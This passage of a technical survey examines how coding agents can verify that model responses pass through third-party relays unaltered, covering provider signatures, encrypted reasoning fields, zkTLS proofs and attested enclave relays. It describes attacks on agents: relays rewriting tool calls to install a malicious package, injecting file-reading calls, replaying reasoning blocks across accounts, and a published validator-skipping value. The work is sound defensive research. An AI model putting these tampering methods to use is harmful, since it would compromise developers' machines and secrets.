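An authenticated session avoids the repeated signatures. The client and provider agree on keys that the relay doesn't have, and the provider adds an authentication code to every chunk, much as TLS does for each record. The client can check each chunk on arrival but can't use the codes to prove to anyone else what the provider sent. An enclave relay, such as the one Xie and colleagues propose, could take the provider's place in the session.

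One risk remains with both checkpoints and authenticated sessions, which is that the agent may act on only part of a response. Suppose the model writes two calls, one to stop a web server and another to start it again. A relay could deliver the first and cut the stream. The agent would have run a genuine, verified command, but the website would be offline. The agent can avoid this only by waiting for the whole response before it acts.

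A compromise is to run harmless calls early and hold the rest. Sun and colleagues stop running code ahead of the model when a statement would start a process, change files or use the network. *Harness Engineering* found that Claude Code already separates tools that only read or search files from those that edit files or run commands, but it does so to decide which calls can safely run in parallel. Even reading can do harm if the relay is dishonest, because the relay could insert a call that reads a password file and the agent would send the contents back through it in the next request. The agent should therefore keep the results of early calls on the developer's machine until the final signature passes.

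### What AEX does not prove

Like other provider signatures, an AEX signature does not show which model weights produced the answer. A reseller could run a small model and sign the output under its own name, and the output would pass every check by a client that trusts the reseller.

The signature also doesn't rule out hidden prompts. The request hash covers what the client sent, and the signer can include a second hash for a changed version of the request. If the provider adds instructions inside its own systems and leaves them out of both hashes, the signature is still valid. Receipts have a similar limit, since they can show who rewrote an answer but not whether the rewrite was sensible.

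The internet standards proposal *AIR v1* (July 2026) described a signed receipt that includes hashes of the input and output and a hash identifying the model. The model hash gives the client a more precise statement to check, but the client still has to trust the signer.

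## The signatures providers already issue, and what adoption would take

sign-c and AEX both depend on the provider signing its responses in a way that clients can check. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already attach cryptographically protected values to many responses, and Anthropic and Google call theirs signatures. However, these values protect the model's reasoning on its way back to the provider, and only the provider can check them.

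Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers hide the full text of those steps from customers. When the model pauses for a tool, it needs that text again to continue, but the provider may not have stored the conversation. So the provider sends the encrypted reasoning to the client, which returns it unread with the tool's output.

### What each provider attaches

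According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of reasoning in a response has a `signature` field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Any readable text next to it is a summary that a different model wrote. When the client returns the block, the API uses the field to check that Claude generated it. Anthropic tells developers not to parse the field.

During a series of tool calls, the client must return these blocks complete and unmodified. A missing block does not always cause an error. The older manual mode requires the model's latest message to begin with one, but the adaptive mode on newer models does not.

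On its newest models, Anthropic also ties each block to the conversation before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block passes this "prefix check" only if the system instructions, the tool descriptions and every earlier message are unchanged. If the check fails, the API rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the affected blocks and continue without them. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

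Google's equivalent is a "thought signature", which Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares to a saved state that lets the model resume its reasoning. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models attach the signature only to the first tool call in a response, or to the last part of the response if there are no tool calls. The API rejects a request that returns a tool call from the current turn without its signature, but omitting the signature from ordinary text causes no error.

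Google attaches a signature to a tool call, but its documentation doesn't state that the signature covers the call's name or arguments. In one of its examples, the model asks for the weather with an argument named `location`, and the client returns the call with the same signature but the argument renamed `city`. This may just be a mistake in the example. Google also publishes a dummy value, `skip_thought_signature_validator`, for tool calls that came from another model, and a relay could use it as easily as a developer.

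OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning too. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined it in May 2026 for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The encrypted text grew when the model reasoned longer, and changing any part of it caused an error. Green concluded that the text was probably produced by authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key both to hide text and to detect changes. Anthropic's field behaved the same way, and Green found no public-key signature inside it, despite its name.

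However, Green could replay an unaltered block in a different session, even on a different account. In one test with GPT-5.5, a social security number from one session's reasoning appeared in a new session on another account. Green inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. At that time, a relay might have been able to influence a model by inserting a saved block into a customer's request.

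Anthropic has since restricted this on four models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Their blocks now work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a relay spreads one conversation over several unlinked accounts, the API would drop the earlier reasoning without reporting an error, and the agent might become slower and use more tokens.

### Why these values don't protect the agent

Suppose a relay alters the command in a response that carries one of these values:

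1. The model asks to run `pip install pyyaml`, and the provider attaches the encrypted reasoning.
2. The relay changes the package name to `bad-yaml` and leaves the encrypted reasoning alone.
3. The agent has no key for checking the value, so it runs the command.
4. The agent sends back the altered command, the encrypted reasoning and the command's output.
5. The relay restores the original command, and the provider's check succeeds.

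Even if the encrypted value covered the command and the relay did not restore the original command, the provider would discover the change only after the agent had run the altered one. The provider's error message would also pass back through the relay, which could hide it.

Anthropic's prefix check ties a block of reasoning to the messages before it. The tool call comes after that block, so the check doesn't solve this problem. Later blocks depend on the tool call, but only on the version the provider received. A relay that sends the provider the same version every time will pass the check.

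The check does make some tampering with requests harder. If a relay changes the system instructions halfway through a session, every earlier block of reasoning becomes invalid. But the relay could make the change from the first request, or choose the option that drops invalid blocks. OpenRouter warns customers that whether this check is enforced on Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

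### How close client-side checking is

Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates how ready twenty governance mechanisms were in September 2026, using four categories: currently deployable, near-term (about two to three years), requires R&D (about five to ten years) and speculative.

Ansari rated tool-call signing "currently deployable" because Anthropic and Google already issue signature values. A second rater, who independently assessed seven of the mechanisms, placed it one step lower, at near-term. The two raters agreed on five of the seven. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 and unweighted kappa was 0.53, but neither figure is precise with only seven mechanisms rated.

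The second rater's answer is more useful for an agent behind a relay. Ansari's top rating requires only that a major provider uses some commercial technology for the mechanism. According to the paper, nobody has deployed the stronger form of signing, which third parties can verify. Ansari expects that other vendors could copy the existing form within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it, but the stronger form would first need further specification.

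Ansari also gave a rating of "requires R&D" to certificates for individual outputs, which would tie each answer to its input, the model's weights and the hardware setup. As of May 22, 2026, none of the four vendors studied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services) offered them. Anthropic's documentation has since expanded to cover Claude Fable 5.2, but the signature it describes is still for the API to check, not the client.

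### Publishing and replacing keys

Luo and colleagues estimate that sign-c would require one key pair per provider and one signature per response. The estimate leaves out the work of replacing keys already stored in installed verifiers.

One solution is to store a different key in the verifier. The provider keeps a root key offline and uses it only to sign a list of the keys that currently sign responses. Suppose it wants to replace its March key:

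1. In late March, it adds the April key to the list and signs the new list with the root key.
2. Verifiers download the list and check it against the root key they already have.
3. On April 1, the provider starts signing responses with the April key.
4. A week later, after any delayed responses have arrived, it removes the March key.

The relay can deliver the list, because it can't forge the root signature. This would help developers who can't reach the provider directly. But if someone stole the March key, a malicious relay could keep delivering the old list so that agents still accepted the stolen key. The list therefore needs an expiry date. If each list lasts seven days, a relay can prolong the use of a stolen key by at most a week, but agents will stop working if the provider fails to publish a new list for a week.

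### Keeping the signature attached

Luo and colleagues suggest putting the signature in an HTTP header named `X-Model-Signature`. Software that doesn't support signing would ignore it. However, a relay creates a new HTTP response for its customer and may omit headers it doesn't recognise. HTTP also sends headers before the body, so an ordinary header can't carry the signature for a streamed answer, because the model hasn't finished the answer when the headers are sent.

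A field in the body avoids the timing problem, but software has to preserve it. Thought signatures show how this can fail. *Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, a design note for the code editor Zed, describes tool calls through OpenRouter and Copilot that failed because the returned conversation lacked a signature. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user of Google's agent toolkit reported that its database component appeared to strip the field before saving the conversation. Both reports concern conversations sent back to Google. If honest software lost a client-verifiable signature on the way to the agent, the agent would have to refuse a genuine response.

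Providers can reduce such losses by agreeing where the signature goes. Google already puts thought signatures in an extra field on the tool call in OpenAI's chat format. AWS's *Thinking encryption* documents Anthropic's signature field in responses from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for reselling models. Anthropic says signatures from one cloud platform generally work on another, except those it ties to accounts. A signature in the response body can therefore survive resale when the companies cooperate.

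With public-key signatures, the provider could give each cloud company a separate key and include all the keys in its signed list. If one company's key were stolen, the provider would then need to replace only that key.

### Agent software, batches and caches

Most developers won't install a separate verifier, so adoption would be much easier if the providers' own software kits did the checking. Google's kits already store and return thought signatures automatically. A kit could also check each response before releasing its tool calls, and refuse unsigned responses by default, since developers often won't switch on a check themselves.

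Signing also has to work for batch requests, whose results the provider may return hours later, so signatures can't expire after a few minutes. Each result should have its own signature, because a single signature over the whole results file would force the client to keep the file intact. The client can generate a random value for each request and store it until the result arrives.

Caching is a problem only when a relay stores complete answers. If two developers ask the same question, the relay may save money by sending the second developer the answer it stored for the first. If each signature is bound to a request containing a fresh random value, the verifier will reject the reused answer as a replay. A developer could allow cached answers for harmless text but not for tool calls. When a provider caches its processing of a repeated prompt, the model still writes a new answer, which the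 provider can sign as usual.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

sign-c uses Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme with small, fast signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public key and then forge signatures. ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, is meant to resist such computers. It comes in three strengths, and its signatures are much larger:

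| Scheme | Public key | One signature | Signatures for a 50-call session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 3.2 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 121 kB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 165 kB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 231 kB |

Even 231 kilobytes over a whole session is little data, less than many web pages use for one photograph. Size matters more in a header. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 4,412 characters in Base64, and the widely used proxy server nginx allows only 4 or 8 kilobytes for a response's headers by default, so some relays would reject the response. Frequent checkpoints in a stream would also add up, since ten of them signed with ML-DSA-65 would add 33 kilobytes to every answer.

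A future quantum computer can't change a command that an agent checked and ran years earlier. In that respect, quantum-resistant signatures are less urgent than quantum-resistant encryption, since an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Waiting is still risky because verifiers with stored keys may stay in use for many years, and an old Ed25519 signature would lose its value as evidence once people could forge new ones.

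A new design could attach both signatures and require both to be valid, for a total of 3,373 bytes with ML-DSA-65. Forging a response would then require breaking both schemes. The verifier must not accept either signature on its own, because a relay that had broken one scheme could remove the other.

### Whether providers have a reason to sign

Anthropic says in a support article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, that it introduced the prefix check to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Without the check, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. The check also disrupts legitimate software that shortens or rewrites old messages, and Anthropic asks the developers of that software to adapt. So at least one provider is willing to impose considerable work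 on its customers to protect its own product.

Signing responses would mostly protect customers. Some of them use relays that resell access in restricted regions or against the provider's terms, and signatures would make those relays safer and more attractive. Providers may therefore see little reason to sign responses, although this is an inference from their interests, not a stated policy. They could make signatures less useful to these relays by signing responses only for approved business accounts.

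Public signatures could also help distillers, because someone selling collected transcripts could prove to buyers that Claude wrote them. And a customer whose conversation leaked could no longer plausibly deny that it was genuine. A provider could publish each private key some time after retiring it, so that anyone could forge old signatures and they would no longer prove anything. But then a company investigating an incident could not rely on them either.

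The commercial case is stronger for companies that run their own relays with the provider's approval. If attackers compromised such a relay, as they did LiteLLM's published packages, the company could use signatures to tell the model's commands from the attackers'. Signatures would also help a provider show that it hadn't sent a harmful command.

Luo and colleagues argue that a single provider and its users can adopt sign-c without waiting for anyone else. The security it gives them does not depend on wider adoption, but the provider would do most of the work for a benefit that goes mostly to its users. Large customers could give the provider a reason to adopt it by requiring signed responses in their contracts.

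## Proving what a provider's server sent without the provider's help

A relay can prove what the provider sent even if the provider doesn't sign its responses. The provider's server authenticates everything it sends over TLS, and two protocols, DECO and TLSNotary, turn this into evidence that someone other than the relay can check. The server needs no changes. Such schemes are often called zkTLS because they use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The relay has to cooperate, so the agent must refuse any response that arrives without a proof.

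### Why a recording proves nothing

Suppose a relay records its TLS session with Anthropic's API and shows the developer the recording and the session keys. The handshake contains a genuine signature from Anthropic's server, but that signature covers only the values used to agree on keys. After the handshake, the relay and the server both hold the keys that protect their messages. The relay could therefore write `pip install bad-yaml` into the response, encrypt it with the server's key and compute a valid authentication code. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited.

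No later calculation can prove that the recording is genuine, because the relay held all the session keys and could have forged it. Another party, the verifier, has to take part during the session and withhold something the relay would need for a forgery.

### Splitting the session keys

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol that lets a user prove a fact from a website, such as a bank balance. For a model call, the relay takes the user's place. The relay and the verifier act together as one TLS client, and neither has the whole key.

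As a small example of how they split the secret, suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23, and after each calculation they divide by 23 and keep the remainder.

1. The server picks the secret number 6, computes 5⁶ and gets 8. It signs the 8 and sends it, so the verifier can check that it came from the provider.
2. The relay picks 3, and 5³ gives 10. The verifier picks 4, and 5⁴ gives 4. The relay multiplies 10 by 4, gets 17 and sends that to the server.
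3. The server computes 17⁶ and gets 12, the shared secret.
4. The relay computes 8³ and gets 6. The verifier computes 8⁴ and gets 2. Multiplied together, these also make 12.

With realistically large numbers, the relay can't compute the shared secret without the verifier's part. (DECO uses elliptic curves, where the two parts are added instead of multiplied.) The relay and verifier together look like an ordinary client to the server.

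The relay and verifier then use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing each other those inputs:

1. They compute the session keys, and each receives only a share.
2. They encrypt the request together. The relay supplies the text, which the verifier can't see, and sends the encrypted result to the provider.
3. The relay receives the encrypted response and passes it to the verifier. It also commits to its own key share, for example by sending a hash of it.
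4. The verifier releases its share. The relay can now decrypt the response and check the provider's authentication code.
5. The relay reveals the response and proves that it matches the encrypted version.

The relay hands over the real response before it can forge one. The commitment in step 3 closes a loophole in AES-GCM, a common TLS cipher. Someone who knows the key can find a different key that decrypts the same data into other text and still passes the integrity check.

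### Revealing the response but not the API key

The request contains the relay's API key, which the relay won't want to show its customers. DECO handles this with a template, a request that is complete except for a blank where the secret goes. The relay proves that it sent the template with only the blank filled in. For a model call, the template would be the agent's request plus a blank for the key. The agent has to specify the position and format of the blank, or a relay could use it to hide an extra instruction.

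The agent should also require the whole response. Zhang and colleagues warn that a dishonest user could send their bank's customer service a message containing `"balance": $5000`, view it in the same session and reveal only those words, as if they showed the account balance. Similarly, a relay could reveal only a command that the model had quoted in its explanation and present it as one the model had asked to run.

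### Letting the verifier forward the traffic

TLSNotary is an open-source project of a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation. In April 2026, TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) announced a cheaper method in which the verifier sits between the relay and the provider. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, it works as follows:

1. The relay carries out a normal TLS handshake through the verifier, which forwards and records the encrypted traffic but can't read it.
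2. After the session, the relay proves in zero knowledge that its secret produces the keys used in the recorded handshake.
3. The verifier checks the provider's authentication code on every recorded piece of the response.
4. The relay reveals the response, and the request without its API key.

This avoids the joint encryption, but it assumes that nobody interferes with the connection between the verifier and the provider. The relay holds the complete keys during the session, so an accomplice on that connection could let the relay complete a genuine handshake and then replace the provider's response with a forgery made with the same keys. The verifier would record the forgery, and every later check would succeed.

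An attacker could get into this position by tampering with DNS or hijacking internet routes, which is much harder than editing JSON inside a relay. But a developer who reaches the internet through the relay operator's VPN would have no protection.

### Who does what in a model call

The agent is well suited to be the verifier because it is already online waiting for the response. If it runs the verifier itself, it doesn't have to trust another organisation to watch the session.

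| | Joint computation | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the provider | The relay | The verifier |
| When the relay can read the response | After the provider finishes sending it | As it arrives |
| Can the agent be the verifier if it can't reach the provider? | Yes | No |
| Extra assumption | None | Nobody intercepts the verifier's connection to the provider |

Proxy mode is therefore a poor fit for developers who use a relay because the provider is unavailable in their region. They would need an outside verifier, called a notary, which takes part in the session and signs a statement about it. A notary is also necessary if an auditor wants to check the response later, because only a party that took part in the session can rely on the proof. Anyone else couldn't rule out that the agent and the relay had invented the session together.

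The agent compares the request revealed by the relay with the one the agent sent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) allows for format conversion by publishing fixed rules for turning the agent's input into a web request and the web response into output. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the provider's domain, then confirms that the request and response follow the rules. An honest relay that converts between providers' formats could pass this check, but would find it harder to pass one that relies on a signature over exact bytes.

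Their scheme doesn't stop a relay from replaying an old notarised response, or from notarising several and choosing among them. An agent that acts as its own verifier avoids both problems because it takes part in each session.

In a chain of relays, the last one has to produce the proof because only it is connected to the provider. The others only need to pass messages along. If the first relay produced the proof from its own session instead, the agent would learn only what the second relay had sent.

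### What happens to streaming

With joint computation, the relay usually can't show the developer any text until the response is complete. TLSNotary (2025) postpones decryption until the session ends because this reduces the work the two parties must do together. They could jointly decrypt each chunk as it arrived, but that would require more messages and more computation.

In proxy mode, the relay can decrypt each chunk and pass it on immediately. The proof still comes at the end, so the agent would have to hold every tool call until then, as it would with a final signature.

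### Measured costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two methods in May, using a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The network speeds and delays below come from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), which used the same simulated connections.

| Connection | Joint computation | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable (20 Mbit/s, 20 ms delay) | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 5G (30 Mbit/s, 30 ms delay) | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
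| Fibre (100 Mbit/s, 15 ms delay) | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Joint computation is slow mainly because the relay must send the verifier about 30 MB of data before the TLS session begins. At 5 Mbit/s, the whole process took about 52 seconds. The handshake also needs about 40 message exchanges, so it takes longer over greater distances. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, joint computation took 13.3 seconds even at 100 Mbit/s, and proxy mode took 6.2 seconds.

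The length of the response matters much less if the relay reveals all of it, because the relay can then give the verifier the key to decrypt traffic in that direction. In tests reported in TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), joint computation took about 14.5 seconds and proxy mode about 1.6 seconds for any response between 1 KB and 51 KB. Hiding one byte of a 51 KB response added about three seconds to each method.

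This shortcut doesn't work for model requests because they contain the API key. Requests also make up most of an agent's traffic because each one repeats the whole conversation.

### The cost of one long agent turn

TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate of how much data the relay would have to send the verifier with joint computation:

25 MB + 10 MB per KB of request + 0.04 MB per KB of response

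Suppose a coding agent's conversation has reached 100,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, the request is 400 KB. If the response is 20 KB, the total is

25 + (400 × 10) + (20 × 0.04) ≈ 4,026 MB

So the relay would send about 4 GB to prove one response. This would take 27 minutes at 20 Mbit/s, more than five minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and 32 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, not counting computation. If requests grew steadily to that length over a session of 50 calls, they would average 200 KB, and the relay would send about 101 GB in total.

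These figures are rough because the formula was a forecast for a 2025 upgrade. It gives 35 MB for the small benchmark that needed about 30 MB in 2026. But even if its estimates were double the true values, joint computation would be impractical for long coding sessions on most connections.

DECO includes a shortcut that lets the relay encrypt the request on its own. The shortcut is safe only when the response identifies the request it answers, as a share price listed with the company's name does. A model's response doesn't normally repeat the conversation, so a relay using the shortcut could send one request and show the agent another.

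Proxy mode looks more practical. In TLSNotary's two sets of tests, proving about 50 KB of partly hidden response took an extra 1.5 to 3 seconds. If proving requests takes as long per kilobyte, a 400 KB request would add 12 to 24 seconds. The median model response in Luo and colleagues' tests took 17.8 seconds, so the proof would roughly double the wait, whereas their signature scheme added almost no time.

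### Tests on live model APIs

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues published tests of TLSNotary on commercial model APIs. They were concerned about a dishonest company hosting the agent, but the same proofs would work against a dishonest relay. A notary took part in each session, and each new message had a 500-byte prompt and a 1 KB response.

| Model | Direct call | First message with proof | 32nd message with proof |
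|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

The first message needed only a small connection to the notary, so its proof added about a second or less. Later messages needed larger connections as the conversation grew. The software prepared each one while the model was still answering the previous message, but with the faster models this did not remove all of the delay. The notary was about 5 milliseconds away over a link of roughly 5 Gbit/s, so a developer at home would wait longer.

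The paper describes the overhead as typically below threefold, but by the 32nd message it exceeded threefold for four of the five models. The comparison may slightly overstate the overhead, because the direct times come from a single short message and a model might take longer to answer a long conversation.

Thirty-two messages of this size add up to only about 48 KB of conversation, and the researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64 KB in each direction. The 400 KB request in the earlier example is more than six times that limit. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep requests short. They also built a trading agent that proves each decision made by Claude Haiku 4.5, and this took 5.8 seconds per decision. That delay matters little to an agent that trades occasionally, but it would add up for a coding agent, which may call the model dozens of times for one task.

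Primus Labs, which develops zkTLS software, also proposes using it to prove agents' calls to models.

### Dishonest notaries and older versions of TLS

A notary that colludes with the relay can sign a statement about a session that never happened. TLSNotary suggests requiring several independent notaries to agree, so that a dishonest relay would have to corrupt most of them. This works for a bank balance, which is the same each time someone asks. But under joint computation, each notary would need its own session, and a language model might write a different command in each, so even honest notaries could disagree. Splitting one notary's work among several organisations would solve this, but TLSNotary says that is not yet practical.

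TLSNotary also supports only TLS 1.2, the version before the current TLS 1.3. Zhang and colleagues outlined how DECO could work with TLS 1.3 but did not build the handshake for it. The roadmap on PSE's *TLSNotary* page lists TLS 1.3 support as paused, with a production-ready release planned for the second half of 2026. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, these proofs would stop working for its API. According to TLSNotary (2025), the original protocol broke this way when websites moved to TLS 1.2.

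### No evidence about the model

A transcript proof can show that the response came unchanged from a particular domain in answer to a particular request. Like a provider's signature, it gives no evidence about which model ran.

To show an agent what the provider sent, a proof must also be for the provider's own domain. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through an endpoint run by another company, RedPill, so their proofs for that model show what RedPill's server sent, not what OpenAI's server sent.

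## Running the relay inside attested hardware

A relay's operator can also give up the ability to alter messages by running the part of the relay that handles plaintext inside an enclave. The hardware produces evidence of this that customers can check. The model provider doesn't have to change anything. In tests, the arrangement added only milliseconds to a model call.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

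Normally, the administrator of a server can read any program's memory and replace its code. An enclave isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In Nitro Enclaves, Amazon Web Services' version, the enclave is a separate virtual machine. The rest of the server, called the host, can reach it only through a local socket.

When an enclave starts, the platform hashes the code it loads to produce the enclave's measurement. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six such values for a Nitro enclave, including hashes of the whole image, its Linux kernel and the application. The build tool prints these three when the operator creates the image, so anyone with the same image knows which values to expect.

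A developer can't inspect a distant enclave, so a verifier on the developer's machine asks for a remote attestation, a signed statement of the measurement. The signature leads back through a chain of certificates to a root key that belongs to AWS. The enclave can add a little data of its own to the statement, and an attested relay uses this space for two values, a nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate:

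```
measurement:       7fb5c55b...  // which code the enclave loaded
nonce:             91c4e07a...  // random value the verifier just sent
certificate hash:  3d20b6f8...  // certificate used on this connection
signature:         ...          // leads back to AWS
```

The nonce stops the operator from presenting an old statement made by an enclave that has since shut down. The certificate hash prevents a less obvious trick. Suppose the operator runs an honest relay inside an enclave and a dishonest one outside it:

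1. The verifier connects to the dishonest relay and sends a nonce.
2. The dishonest relay passes the nonce to the enclave, which returns a genuine statement.
3. The dishonest relay hands that statement to the verifier.

If the statement contained only the measurement and the nonce, both would be correct, and the developer would send the request to the dishonest relay. With the certificate hash included, the verifier can detect the substitution because the hash doesn't match the certificate on its connection. The dishonest relay can't use the enclave's certificate, since the matching private key never leaves the enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes designs that bind only a nonce as weak for this reason.

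An attacker could also steer a connection to the wrong enclave, because enclaves running the same code on different machines have the same measurement. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a formal analysis, found such "diversion attacks" against Intel's protocol for attested TLS and against a draft internet standard. They matter less for a relay that stores nothing between requests, because the other enclave would treat the messages the same way. The developer would be worse off only if the attacker could physically tamper with the other machine.

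The verifier must also reject an all-zero measurement, which AWS issues when the operator starts an enclave in debug mode or with a console attached.

### Tracing a measurement to source code

A dishonest operator could load an enclave with a relay that swaps package names, and the platform would accurately attest that this program was running. The measurement becomes useful only when the developer knows what the measured code does. Xie and colleagues set out a procedure for this in AEGIS, the attested relay they published in June 2026:

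1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement in a signed manifest, and adds the manifest to a public transparency log.
2. The developer, or a coding agent working for the developer, reads the code and checks that it forwards messages unchanged.
3. The developer builds the code and confirms that it produces the same measurement.
4. The verifier checks that the manifest is in the log, then pins the measurement.

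Step 3 requires a reproducible build. Building the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because build tools insert the current time or fetch newer versions of libraries, and any difference would change the measurement. A reproducible build holds these inputs constant, so everyone who starts from the same source gets the same file.

The log makes it harder for an operator to target one developer with a malicious version, because that version has to appear in public too. Without the log, the operator could publish an honest version and give the targeted developer a manifest for a different one, hoping that the developer would not read the code closely.

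A log of this kind hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the log's operator signs. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular manifest takes only about 20 hashes, one for each level. The verifier combines them with the manifest's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed one. A second proof shows that entries have only been added since the verifier last checked. The operator could still show two customers different histories, and detecting that requires independent monitors to compare what they have received.

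Few developers will read a relay's source code and build it themselves. AEGIS also lets a verifier accept a new measurement signed by a key it already trusts, such as a security firm's. The developer then depends on how carefully the firm reviewed the code.

### How AEGIS handles a request

AEGIS splits the relay between the enclave and the host. The enclave terminates the developer's TLS connection, forwards messages and holds the list of permitted destinations. Everything else stays on the host, including customer accounts, billing, provider credentials and the choice of which provider account to use. On the developer's machine, the agent sends its traffic to a local verifier, which Xie and colleagues call a sidecar.

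1. The verifier connects to the enclave and sends a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation.
2. The verifier checks the signature, the debugging status, the pinned measurement, the nonce and the certificate. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
3. The verifier sends the agent's request and the developer's relay credential over the connection it has just checked.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and passes the credential to the host, with labels such as the model's name but without the body of the request.
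5. The host approves the customer and replies with the name of a provider, the name of an endpoint policy and a provider credential.
6. The enclave looks up the policy name in its own list to find the web address. It refuses any name that isn't on the list.
7. The enclave opens a TLS connection to that address, checks the provider's certificate, replaces the relay credential with the provider's and sends the body unchanged.
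8. As the response arrives, the enclave passes each piece to the verifier unchanged. It sends the end-of-stream marker only if the provider's stream finished.
9. The enclave reports the token counts, status and timing to the host for billing.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once per session. The others repeat for every request.

The host carries all of this traffic, but the traffic is encrypted on both sides of the enclave. In the earlier example, the operator could not change `pip install pyyaml` to `pip install bad-yaml`, because they could not find the command in the encrypted data. Changing the encrypted bytes blindly would make the connection fail.

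The destination list is part of the measured code because encryption alone would not stop the host from redirecting requests. If the host could supply a web address, it could connect the enclave to a server the host controls, which would receive the request in plaintext and could return any response. In AEGIS, the messages between host and enclave have 18 fields, none of which can hold a web address or any part of the conversation. The prototype's list has three valid choices, so the host can influence the destination by at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) per request.

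The host can't substitute another model by changing the model name, either. When Xie and colleagues gave the host a different model name from the one in the request, the provider still received the name in the request. The developer also gets the provider's token counts unaltered and can compare them with the relay's bill.

### Checking before sending or afterwards

A client can check an attested relay before sending a request, as AEGIS does, or verify a signed receipt after the answer arrives. An agent that waits for the receipt before running a command can detect a changed command in time, but the receipt can't protect a password in the request, because the client has already sent it.

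Checking the relay first also suits agents that run tool calls before the stream ends, because a receipt would not be available yet. In AEGIS, the verifier has already tied the connection to the audited code, so TLS authenticates each piece of the response as it arrives, although the host can still cut the stream short.

But a saved AEGIS session, like any TLS recording, would not convince an auditor. For customers who need evidence to show others, Xie and colleagues suggest adding receipts that include the client's nonce.

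### The faithful-relay guarantee

Xie and colleagues state AEGIS's main integrity guarantee as a limit on the operator's chance of success. Let b be the request that the client sent and b′ the one that the provider received. Let r be the provider's response and r′ the one that the client accepted. Then

P(b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r) ≤ p(enclave) + p(client connection) + p(provider connection)

The terms on the right are the operator's chances of making the enclave depart from its program, breaking the encrypted connection between client and enclave, and breaking the one between enclave and provider. If all three are negligible, so is the chance of an undetected change, though the operator can still make requests fail.

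The formula assumes that the enclave is running the audited program and that this program forwards messages byte for byte. A separate result covers the first assumption and adds the chances that someone could forge an attestation, forge the operator's signature or find two enclave images with the same measurement. The second assumption rests on code review and tests. The researchers sent the relay unusual inputs, such as images, nested tool calls and oddly encoded text, and confirmed that every byte came through, but they have not proved this for all inputs.

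They also checked a simplified model of the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. It found none. When they removed the link between the attestation and the connection's key, ProVerif could no longer prove that the request stays secret or that the response comes from the provider.

### What the security tests found

Xie and colleagues carried out the attacks that Liu and colleagues had described, first on an ordinary relay and then on AEGIS. They also tested other ways the host could interfere and how each relay handled a failed connection.

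| Event | Ordinary relay | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Operator rewrites a tool call | Succeeds | Blocked: the host can't read or change the response |
| Operator swaps a package name | Succeeds | Blocked in the same way |
| Operator rewrites only on a trigger | Succeeds | Blocked in the same way |
| Operator searches the traffic for secrets | Succeeds | Blocked: the host sees only encrypted data |
| Host names an unknown provider or policy | Host chooses the route | Enclave refuses |
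| A redirect points to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Enclave doesn't follow it |
| Customer's credential would go to the provider | Leaks | Enclave removes it |
| Provider account fails before answering | Host retries | Enclave tries another account |
| Connection fails partway through an answer | Relay may repeat the request | Enclave doesn't retry |

The first four results follow from the design, since those attacks all require plaintext. The tests are more useful for checking whether the software implements the design. For example, the researchers recorded the host's network traffic during a live response and found neither the prompt nor the answer in readable form.

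### What the enclave costs

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds of latency. The same relay code running as an ordinary program on the host added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and the local verifier account for the other 2.0. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds.

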